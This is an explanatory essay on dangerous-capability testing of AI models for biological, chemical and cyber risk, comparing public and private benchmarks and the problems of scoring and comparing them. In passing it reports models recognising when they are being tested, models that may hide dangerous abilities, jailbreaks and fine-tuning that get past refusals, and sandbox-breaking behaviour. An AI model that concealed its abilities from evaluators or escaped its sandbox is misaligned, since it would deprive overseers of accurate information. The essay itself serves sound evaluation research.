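# Public and Private Tests for Dangerous AI Capabilities

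## What dangerous-capability tests are and who gets to see them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, even if it doesn't do so by default. These tests usually cover help with biological or chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. Companies that build the most capable language models run them before a release, and independent evaluators and government institutes also run them. Anyone can download some of these tests and read every question, but others stay inside the organisation that wrote them. Researchers disagree about which practice gives the more useful measurement.

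*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of dangerous-capability testing. It deals with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and it distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it tends to use its abilities to cause harm. Its list of nine dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, and the ability to escape its environment and keep running elsewhere. As a rule of thumb, the paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself misbehaves. Because of that assumption, evaluators care about ability even in a model that behaves well.

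### Ability, refusal and general skill

A refusal test, by contrast, measures how often a model declines harmful requests, so a model that knows a great deal about pathogens can do very well. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, refusals can hide what a model knows, because a question it declines scores zero, just like one it cannot answer. The difference matters because users sometimes get past refusals, either with a jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat the safety training) or by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on their own examples). The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry association's account of its members' practice, describes one remedy, in which developers keep "low-refusal" versions of a model purely for testing.

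In practice, a model's result on one of these two measurements is only a partial guide to its result on the other. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models in the chemical and biological domain. It measured their knowledge with four-choice questions, their resistance with an automated adversary that pressed them over several turns, and the usability of their harmful answers when they complied. Correlations between the three measures ran from 0.33 to 0.56, and models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in resistance. The exact coefficients are uncertain because twelve models is a small sample. Still, a reader can infer rather little from a model's refusal rate about what it could do once someone got past its refusals.

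Dangerous-capability evaluations overlap with tests of general skill. Developers use broad knowledge tests as early indicators of danger, since a model that improves at science in general usually improves at the hazardous parts of it. A dangerous-capability evaluation differs by starting from a threat model, which describes how a particular kind of person might cause a particular harm and what currently stops them. If experts think that novices fail at biological weapons because they lack laboratory skill, the evaluator tests whether the model can supply that skill. The questions may look harmless. For example, LAB-Bench, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the common biological tests, consists of practical biology research tasks.

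### The parts of a test

Here is an invented item from an imaginary test of bicycle repair:

> A cyclist fits a new chain. It skips when she pedals hard, but only on the rear sprocket she uses most. What is the most likely cause? (A) The chain is too long. (B) The sprocket's teeth have worn to fit the old chain. (C) The wheel bearing is loose. (D) The chain needs oil.

The answer key lists B as the correct answer, and the scoring rule awards one point for B and nothing for any other answer. The question, key and rule together make up one test item. The test score is the share of items the model gets right. A model that guesses at random will score about 25 per cent, so that is the baseline.

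Evaluators can score even an item this simple in different ways. They can let the model write freely and search its text for a letter, or skip the writing and check which of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the second method on 408 chemistry questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. The harness is the software that presents the items, gives the model any tools it may use, and records the result. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, uses "evaluation protocol" for the whole set of procedures, from choosing the items to scoring them.

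An open-ended version of the bicycle item ("explain how you would find the fault") needs a rubric and a grader, which is often another language model. The choice of grader can change the scores a lot. When Jin and colleagues compared their automated judge with three human experts, the judge ranked answers in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them about 24 points higher for resistance and 18 points higher for harm, on a 100-point scale. They use the judge to rank models and don't treat its scores as absolute levels of risk.

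Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of memory bugs. A second team gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and instructions that structure its work), and it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

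Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task 20 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether the attacker can tell a working exploit from a broken one. An attacker who can do so can keep trying until one works, but one who can't gains much less from the extra attempts.

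A test's owner can publish its design and withhold its content, so arguments about publication should distinguish the two, as Truong, Wang and colleagues do in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Test content is the items, the answer keys, the rule for matching a model's output to a key, and the method of adding up the scores. Test design is the account of what the test measures and the evidence that it does. For the bicycle test, the design might include a claim that it measures fault-finding and a study in which working mechanics outscored beginners.

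### From a score to a release decision

Developers connect test results to decisions through capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, compares twelve such policies, nine of which contain thresholds. In the version METR quotes, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

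A multiple-choice score alone can't establish whether a model gives "meaningful help to novices." The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough sequence of tests, in which a developer first compares the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the developer can stop. If it scores higher and may be near a threshold, the developer tests it for the specific skills that experts think novices lack, often comparing its scores with those of human experts. If the model does well on those tests too, the developer may run a simulation in which novices attempt a stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model and some without, and measure the difference. Companies often run these stages in parallel or out of order.

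Published question sets are mostly useful at the first stage, where they are cheap and quick to run. The later stages cost more and rely more on judgement, but a developer facing a close decision will want them. A public score therefore rarely decides whether a model is released, though developers differ in how much weight they give it. METR identifies xAI and Magic as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

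When a model completes a dangerous task, evaluators know it can do the task. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators learn much less from a failure, because a better prompt or tool might have produced a success, so tests can put a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The same report describes a newer difficulty, evaluation awareness, in which models have become more likely to recognise that they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

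### Who can read the items

Tests for dangerous capabilities range from public to private. A public suite is one that anyone can download and run. A private test is one whose items a developer, an outside evaluator or a government withholds from the public.

| Arrangement | Who can read the items | Whose models can take the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fully published | Anyone | Anyone's |
| Published in part | Anyone, for the open part; the holder, for the rest | Anyone's on the open part; on the rest, those the holder tests |
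| Shared under conditions | Developers who accept the terms | Those developers' |
| Held by one developer | That developer's staff | Usually its own |
| Held by an outside evaluator | The evaluator's staff | Any that the evaluator can get access to |
| Classified | People with government clearance | Those that the government tests |

A test can be partly published in several ways. The holder may publish some items and keep others private as a held-out set, so that scores on the two can be compared. For FUSE, Jin and colleagues release the framework, the score for each item and the scripts for reproducing their results, but they put the hazardous prompts and answers under controlled access.

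The last column of the table does not follow from the middle one, because "public" describes who can read the test items, while "shared" describes whether several developers' models face the same test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) has started a programme that runs volunteers' models on blind data in a sealed environment, with common metrics and scoring. The programme shares a test without publishing it, although it covers AI performance in general and not dangerous capabilities. If only one company runs a published test, or if five companies run it in five different ways, the measurement is hardly shared.

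The term "private" also needs care, because a test hidden from the public can still be visible to the company being tested. When an outside evaluator runs private items through a developer's API, the interface through which outsiders send queries to a model, the developer receives the prompts in plain text. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) starts from this problem. Evaluators have long relied on contracts and promises not to log the queries, but these safeguards depend on the evaluator trusting the developer. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the evaluator can run the test on its own machines without exposing the items to the developer.

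### How the dispute began

The first dangerous-capability tests were hard to share. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes the field as then relying largely on "qualitative and bespoke techniques" such as red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangerous behaviour. Another laboratory could not easily repeat these tests and compare results.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They published the questions because developers' own tests were "private, manual, and highly-specific". They argued that secrecy kept other scientists from studying how to measure and reduce the risk, and that the developers' tests covered so few routes to harm that a low score gave little assurance about the others.

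Only the first of these is an argument for publication, since a private test could also be broad. Publication was urgent for them because of unlearning, which is training meant to remove a chosen body of knowledge from a model. Researchers outside the big companies had unlearning methods to try but no public benchmark of hazardous knowledge to test them on.

Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a high score might still lack the reasoning to use its knowledge, but that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge it would need to help. The second claim is in tension with Barnett and Thiergart's point about lower bounds. It is more defensible for multiple-choice questions than for a long hacking task, because it takes less work to get a model to show what it knows on a question with four options. But it assumes that nobody has trained the model in a way that lowers its score while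 leaving the knowledge recoverable.

By April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum counted WMDP among the commonly used tests. Two questions determine whether publishing it achieved what a shared measurement needs, and a test could do well on one and badly on the other.

It is unclear whether published test questions give a common basis for comparing developers. Using the same questions helps, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers may run and score the same test inconsistently, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

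The other question is whether publication spoils the measurement. Contamination is a change in score that occurs because items, answers or close variants were in the training data, or because the model could find them during the test. It can inflate a score, while unlearning or filtering aimed at the test's subject can lower it. A test may also reach saturation, where leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination, and Truong and colleagues propose keeping content private and publishing only the design. However, secrecy may work better for some tests than for others. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of general AI benchmarks, private items reduced the gaming of scores much more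 on some benchmarks than on others.

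## What public test items contain and what is left out

Questions about the exact steps for making a weapon would measure hazardous knowledge most directly, but publishing them with an answer key would be irresponsible. Public tests usually contain questions about closely related knowledge instead. The main example in biology and chemistry is WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and the WMDP paper describes in some detail how its questions were filtered.

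### How Li and colleagues filtered WMDP

Of WMDP's 3,668 questions, 1,987 are on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning. An earlier version had 4,157 questions and cost over $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. Green covers what any student might learn, such as basic cell biology or the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. Red covers directly dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for a pathogen or the means to attack a power grid. Yellow lies between them and includes expert-level virology and the skills for finding flaws in software. WMDP contains yellow questions, and Li and colleagues hoped that scores on them would track a model's red knowledge.

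The writers looked for yellow questions in three kinds of knowledge. The first is precursors of the danger, such as existing research on enhanced pathogens, which comes before the design of a new one. The second is neighbours of the danger. Questions on a topic such as chemical synthesis range from harmless to very sensitive, and the writers collected those near the boundary. The third is components of the danger. A cyberweapon needs several parts, so the writers asked about the parts separately and favoured those with mainly offensive uses.

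WMDP's questions are based on the stages of an attack, which for biology run from the idea through design, building and testing to release. The questions cover these stages unevenly, and some of the gaps are deliberate. For release, for example, WMDP uses questions about the history of bioweapons and adds nothing further about pandemic pathogens. The cybersecurity questions concentrate on finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, because the paper treats this as the hardest part of most attacks. In the earlier version, 1,455 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions belong to that stage and only 21 to reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target. An overall WMDP score therefore gives much more weight to some stages than to others.

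The filtering then had three stages:

- Experts flagged any question that seemed sensitive under their own view of the risks, and the team dropped every flagged question at once.
- Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two further experts looked at each question in those subjects and judged whether it was sensitive.
- Outside lawyers helped the team to check the dataset against US export controls, which restrict the spread of some technical information as well as physical goods.

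The team judged 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish, or about 7 per cent of the total when added to the 1,520 in the earlier version. So even experts who were trying to write publishable questions sometimes wrote hazardous ones, which is a good reason to have other people check their questions.

Li and colleagues kept the 122 questions as a private set and used it to test whether yellow knowledge tracks red knowledge. They gave both sets to two open-weight models, before and after unlearning, and each model's accuracy was similar on the two sets. This is useful but limited evidence that the filter preserved what the test measures. With 122 questions, chance alone can move a score by eight or nine percentage points either way, and the private set covers only biology. The questions are also multiple-choice, so a match between the two sets suggests that models which know the yellow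 facts also know the red ones, but it does not show whether they could guide anyone through the work.

### The other biology tests

LAB-Bench needed much less filtering because its makers wanted to measure how useful a model is to ordinary biologists. Developers later borrowed parts of it for safety testing. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes both the original and its successor.

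For the original protocol questions, the question writers introduced an error into a published laboratory procedure, and the model has to work out what went wrong. In a baking equivalent, a bread recipe might be changed to use water hot enough to kill the yeast, and the model would have to explain why the loaf came out flat. In the sequence questions, the model reads and manipulates strings of DNA or protein letters, which a biologist would normally do with software. Each cloning question describes a real project in which a biologist needs to join pieces of DNA so that cells will copy them, and tests a narrow part of the plan.

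These tasks are closer to laboratory work than a quiz is, but Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that they are artificial in several ways. The original questions were multiple-choice to make grading easier, and the prompt contained the DNA sequences, so the model never had to find them in a file or database. Models have since exceeded the human score on the cloning questions, although Laurent and colleagues caution that the human comparison had weaknesses.

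LABBench2 removes some of these aids. It has 1,912 tasks, including 125 on protocols and 400 on sequences. It also has 14 cloning tasks in which the model must design the whole procedure, and a program then checks the design by simulation. On the kinds of task that both tests include, accuracy was 26 to 46 per cent lower on LABBench2, depending on the model. Some of the models' success on the original test therefore came from the convenient form of the questions rather than from biological skill.

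BioLP-bench, which Ivanov published in 2024, is narrower. It concentrates on laboratory protocols, and the model's job is again to find errors in them.

### The hacking tests

Hacking tests can come closer to the real activity, because testers can safely stage a break-in on a computer and check whether it worked. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The tasks cover areas such as cryptography, web security and forensics.

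In Cybench, the model controls a computer loaded with standard security tools. It issues commands one at a time and reads the output of each, until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. To solve one task, it might have to find a leaked password in a file, spot a mistake in the login code, write an exploit and read the flag. It scores one point for the correct flag and nothing otherwise. Because many tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, Zhang and colleagues also divided them into smaller questions that earn partial credit.

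Cybench uses as its human baseline the time the first team in the competition took to solve each task, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This time predicted difficulty for models well. Without the smaller questions as a guide, no model in the paper solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. But this is the fastest team's time, so a typical professional would presumably need longer. Times from different contests are also hard to compare because the entrants differed.

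*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,507 flaws that had existed in 188 real software projects, rather than on puzzles. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs into open-source programs to find flaws. A model receives a short description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The median project has about 387,000 lines of code, and the median repair changed seven lines.

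The evaluator runs the model's input on the program before and after the repair, with extra checks that force a crash when the program misuses memory. The input counts as a success only if the old version crashes and the repaired version doesn't, since this links the crash to the flaw in question. Wang and colleagues can also vary how much help the model gets, from the code with no description at the hardest level to the repair itself at the easiest.

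CyberGym's human comparison is looser than Cybench's. CyberGym cites an earlier study in which security experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Those experts weren't working on CyberGym's tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide to the labour involved and isn't a score for models to beat.

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends the approach to 920 flaws in 139 projects. In this version an agent has to find the flaw, produce an input that triggers it and write the repair.

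### What low and high scores mean

Every one of these tests measures something short of the harm itself.

| Test | What the model does | What an attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Picks the right answer from four | The ability to combine many facts into a working plan |
| LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench | Finds errors in protocols; LAB-Bench also covers sequences and cloning plans | Equipment, materials and practical skill with a dangerous organism |
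| Cybench | Retrieves a flag from a system built to be breakable | A route into a real system that may have no such opening |
| CyberGym | Crashes a program through a known flaw | A way to turn the crash into control of a target |

This gap is why Li and colleagues put more trust in a low score than in a high one. In an invented example, 20 models out of 100 could really help someone build a weapon, and 19 of those 20 score above some cutoff on a knowledge test. Of the 80 harmless models, 48 also score above it because of their general scientific skill. Only one of the 33 models below the cutoff is then dangerous (3 per cent), compared with 19 of the 67 above it (28 per cent). A low score nearly rules out danger, but a high score only raises the estimate from 20 per cent to 28. Suppose models then improve at science in general until 76 of the 80 harmless ones pass the cutoff. Now 19 of the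 95 high scorers are dangerous, which is 20 per cent again, so the evaluator no longer learns anything from a high score.

When WMDP came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 already answered 81.6 per cent of its biology questions correctly, and Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, answered 65.5 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Li and colleagues point out that many of these questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A model that has memorised a fact may do as well on such a question as one that understands it. The researchers suggest using a high score as a trigger for closer examination, such as red-teaming by biosecurity experts, and a high score seems to justify little more than that.

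A low score is reassuring only if the test covers the knowledge that matters and the elicitation was thorough. CyberGym shows how easily elicitation can fall short on long tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini scored poorly partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation. GPT-5's score rose from 7.7 to 22.0 per cent when Wang and colleagues let it reason at length before acting.

### Epoch AI's ranking of the biology tests

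*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, June 2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, examined the biological tests that eight developers reported. It found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. The non-profit SecureBio has described the Virology Capabilities Test publicly but has not released its items for general download.

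They judged the virology test "substantially more informative" about real biological risk than the other two. It covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories, and its questions draw on tacit knowledge, the know-how that researchers pick up at work and rarely write down. Its writers also tried to avoid questions whose answers are on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

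Ho and Berg criticized LAB-Bench for covering biology in general and for basing its protocol questions on planted errors that may not resemble the mistakes people make in practice. A real attacker could also look up the correct version of a public protocol, so it is unclear what skill these questions isolate. WMDP's questions often reminded them of a science quiz. They thought this might be because its makers wanted a target for unlearning more than a measure of laboratory skill.

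Ho and Berg give good reasons for their ranking, but it is a judgement. In the evidence they discuss, nobody has checked any of the three tests against how well people perform in a laboratory with a model's help. They were also sceptical of inferring real help from question-and-answer scores, including those on the virology test.

Some sceptics go further and argue that no written test can measure the real obstacles. Certain skills come only with practice, and making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg accept that existing tests barely measure either obstacle, but they doubt that hands-on skill matters as much as the sceptics think. Li and colleagues had already defended testing knowledge, arguing that automation and outsourcing may make equipment easier to get and that some knowledge helps an attacker work around a lack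 of it. Both replies make the risk plausible without showing how large it is. Ho and Berg similarly concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because nobody could rule out the danger.

### The case for publishing the items

The complaints about LAB-Bench and WMDP are an argument for publishing tests, because Ho and Berg could read sample questions and say what was wrong with them. They could do much less with a private test. In Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a bioweapon, participants who had only the internet scored 25 per cent, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125 per cent. This might make sense if scores can exceed 100 per cent, but readers couldn't tell whether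 they can, because Anthropic had published neither the range of scores nor the marking scheme.

Readers can check some claims about a test from its design and results, without seeing the questions. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described the virology test as saturated because models had passed the expert score. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best published result they knew of was 43.8 per cent.

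People need to see a test item to find its faults, and even careful test makers publish some faulty items. When Wang and colleagues checked their agents' output, they found 18 cases in which the software's maintainers had not completely repaired the original flaw. Under CyberGym's scoring rule, a model could trigger the right flaw in these cases and still fail, because the supposedly repaired version would crash too. The team corrected these tasks by substituting a later repair. They had also used a language model to remove tasks with uninformative descriptions. People who checked a sample of 300 found this filter 96 per cent precise, which would leave perhaps a few dozen poor descriptions among the 1,507 tasks for anyone who downloads CyberGym to look for.

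Publication also lets other people rerun the test. When Cybench came out, OpenAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute already had capture-the-flag tests, but outsiders could not easily run them. Zhang and colleagues released Cybench's code and data and included a script that solves each task, so users can check whether a failure came from the model or from a broken server. A full run of CyberGym cost about $3,000 for a leading model without extended reasoning, and users with smaller budgets can run a random subset of 300 tasks. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have all reported CyberGym results.

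### The worry that items teach

However, a published test could help someone who wants to cause harm. A question published with its answer gives the reader a fact. Even without the answer, the question can be a hint, because it shows which problem an expert thought worth solving. Li and colleagues raised a broader version of this worry about their own work, writing that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use".

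The WMDP paper responds to concerns about publishing its questions by pointing to its filtering. Filtering deals fairly well with the risk from single items, since several experts looked at each biology and chemistry question and much of the material was already in open papers or routine online sources. It deals less well with the risk that the full set could serve as a roadmap, because a collection of individually harmless questions still shows which topics its writers connected with weapons. A determined reader would probably learn little new from WMDP's broad categories, but would learn more from a more detailed test. A test maker who wants items closer to the danger, so that a high score is meaningful, therefore also has a stronger reason to keep them private.

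Zhang and colleagues had an easier case for publishing, since the contest organisers had already released the challenges with detailed solutions. They argued that similar tools were already available, that defenders would benefit from better ones, and that governments needed evidence anyone could check. They also noted that agents in 2024 could not complete difficult tasks, though they conceded that this might soon change. This last argument weakens as models improve, but the others do not depend on it.

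As a safeguard, CyberGym includes only flaws that maintainers had repaired at least three months earlier. This delay protects people who install updates but does less for those who don't, and Wang and colleagues note that attackers routinely study repairs to attack systems that lack them. But OSS-Fuzz and the projects had already made the flaws and repairs public, so the test mainly makes existing information easier to use.

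Running the test can also produce hazardous information that none of the items contain. While trying to reproduce old flaws, the agents sometimes crashed current versions of the software, and about ten of these crashes revealed flaws that nobody had reported. A separate search across 431 projects found 25 more. Wang and colleagues told the maintainers and withheld the inputs that triggered the flaws until a repair was ready or 90 days had passed. Others who run the test will have to decide what to do with anything their agents find.

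## When two developers' scores on the same test can be compared

OpenAI and Anthropic both report scores on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote system. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39 per cent, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the blogger thezvi. Because each company tested its own model, and a score depends on more than the questions, these figures can't show that OpenAI's model is the stronger attacker, though it may well be.

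The two runs seem to have been different. No whole number of tasks out of 869 rounds to 48.5 per cent, since 421 tasks would be 48.4 per cent and 422 would be 48.6. OpenAI probably averaged several runs or used a different set of tasks.

### What has to match besides the items

For a fair comparison, two developers need to match on at least these points:

- the subset of items they used
- the prompts, including the form of answer they asked for
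- the tools the model could use
- the number of attempts at each item
- the token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write while it works (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word)
- whether the model's safeguards were on or off
- the exact version of the model
- how they scored refusals

The same model can get a different score depending on which of a test's tasks the developer uses. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 ExploitGym tasks, or 39 per cent. According to thezvi, some of the tasks can't be solved. If a developer left out 100 impossible tasks (an invented number), the same 341 successes would give a score of 44 per cent. Google DeepMind used only five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill, because of security concerns about internet access. This comes from a table of companies' safety tests by the Future of Life Institute,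 a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

The answer format can matter as much. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, report that OpenAI's o3 scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test when OpenAI asked it to pick a single correct answer, and 44 per cent when SecureBio later asked it to identify every correct answer. The question sets also differed slightly, because OpenAI had used an early version.

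The effect of the token budget is easiest to see on long hacking tasks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested seven models on two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with the computing power the models used during the test, meaning that each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same amount to the result, and it didn't level off. If that amount were five steps, a developer who allowed 100 million tokens would report five more completed steps for the same model than one who allowed 10 million.

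Safeguards can even change which model answers a test question. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the version open to everyone, blocks exploit-writing and most biology research. When it blocks a request, Anthropic answers with an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). So an outsider who ran a biology test on Fable 5.2 would be measuring Opus 5 on some of the questions, and could easily mistake the result for Fable's own ability.

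A model's name doesn't identify which version someone tested, either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of an OpenAI model, all built on the same checkpoint, or saved state of the trained model. With its system-level filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Two people testing these variants two weeks apart could have reported opposite results for the same model.

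Evaluators must also decide how to score refusals. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right, it scores 60 per cent when refusals count as failures and 75 per cent when the evaluator leaves them out. Leaving them out can bias the score, because the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier than the ones it refuses. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI found its specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, did better than the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing.

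### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts allowed per task can affect scores more than most real differences between models do. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving any given task, and its attempts are independent. Its pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If one developer publishes the 30 per cent figure and another publishes the 97 per cent figure, a reader could mistake two identical models for a weak one and a nearly perfect one.

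A single-attempt score can be converted into a pass@10 score, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts, only if every task is equally hard for the model. If a model always solves 30 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest, it scores 30 on both measures, because extra attempts don't help. If it solves half of the tasks 60 per cent of the time and never solves the other half, its single-attempt score is again 30, but its pass@10 is about 50. A single-attempt score of 30 is therefore compatible with a pass@10 anywhere from 30 to 97, the figure when all tasks are equally hard. To compare two developers who allowed different numbers of attempts, a reader needs the success rate on each task.

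### How large a gap has to be

Even under identical conditions, a small test gives an imprecise score. The standard error measures how much a score would typically change if the test makers had happened to choose a different set of similar tasks. For a score p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 50 per cent, the standard error is about 8 percentage points on Cybench's 40 tasks and 1.3 on CyberGym's 1,507. A range of two standard errors on either side of the score would contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. That range is 34 to 66 per cent on Cybench and 47 to 53 per cent on CyberGym.

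The figure for CyberGym is somewhat optimistic because the software flaws it uses come from only 188 projects. A model that copes with one flaw in a project probably has a better chance with the next, so the tasks provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated tasks would. Similarly, running the same 40 Cybench tasks many times removes the luck of individual attempts, but the result still depends on those 40 tasks.

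When two models take the same tasks, the tasks that only one of them solves are more useful for comparing them than the totals, because an easy set of tasks raises both totals. Suppose model A solves 20 of 40 tasks and model B solves 17, with five solved only by A and two only by B. If the models were equally good, each of those seven tasks would be equally likely to have been solved by A or by B, and a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45 per cent of the time, so A's lead is very weak evidence that it is better. This calculation requires results for each task and can't be done from the overall percentages in two system cards (the documents in which developers describe a model and its safety tests). Two developers can match up those results only if they ran the same tasks.

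The 9-point gap on ExploitGym is much too large to be due to chance, since with 869 tasks each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If OpenAI's model isn't really better, the gap must come from differences in the test conditions.

### What developers publish

In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that readers rarely learned how one company's model performed on another company's biological tests, except on published benchmarks that leading models had already saturated. For example, Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but they could not tell how it would have done in Anthropic's trial on planning to acquire a bioweapon. Anthropic also reported more biological evaluations, with ten for Claude Opus 4 compared with OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published whether they ran any.

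The Future of Life Institute's table covers eight companies and their leading models of 2025, including some released after Ho and Berg wrote. Four of the companies used at least one of the common tests:

| Test | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | xAI, Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Version with images | Version with images | Single-answer version | Text questions only |
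| LAB-Bench | Some subsets | Protocol questions, made open-ended | Three subsets | Not listed |
| WMDP | Not listed | Not listed | Biology and chemistry | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
| Cybench | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

Only the virology test appears in all four columns, and the companies used at least three forms of it. The table has no named biological or cybersecurity test for the other four companies, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Meta described its testing in general terms.

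Of these companies, xAI comes closest to using only tests that others can run. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives scores on WMDP, BioLP-bench, the text questions of the virology test and Cybench. xAI removed the model's safeguards for these tests. Grok 4 solved 43 per cent of the Cybench tasks. xAI ran them with Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK institute, and gave the model no intermediate questions to guide it. Another developer could attempt the same test from these details, though xAI doesn't state the number of attempts or the token budget.

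The same card shows how much a score can depend on test conditions. On the virology test, Grok 4 scored 60 per cent through xAI's API and 71 per cent in its consumer web version. The difference might come from the web version's instructions or tools, but xAI doesn't explain it. On BioLP-bench, the API version scored higher, with 47 per cent to the web version's 44.

xAI also describes both versions as superhuman at the virology test, because they scored far above the experts' 22.1 per cent. The experts, though, had taken the harder form of the test. xAI doesn't state which form it used, and it left out the questions with images. Grok 4 may still be better than the experts, since the gap is large, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

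By late 2026, companies' cybersecurity tests overlapped a little more than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days apart in September, and both companies had used ExploitGym. OpenAI also used it to test whether the model would leave a decoy target alone while struggling with a difficult problem. A good result on that test reflects the model's behaviour and gives no information about how well it can hack.

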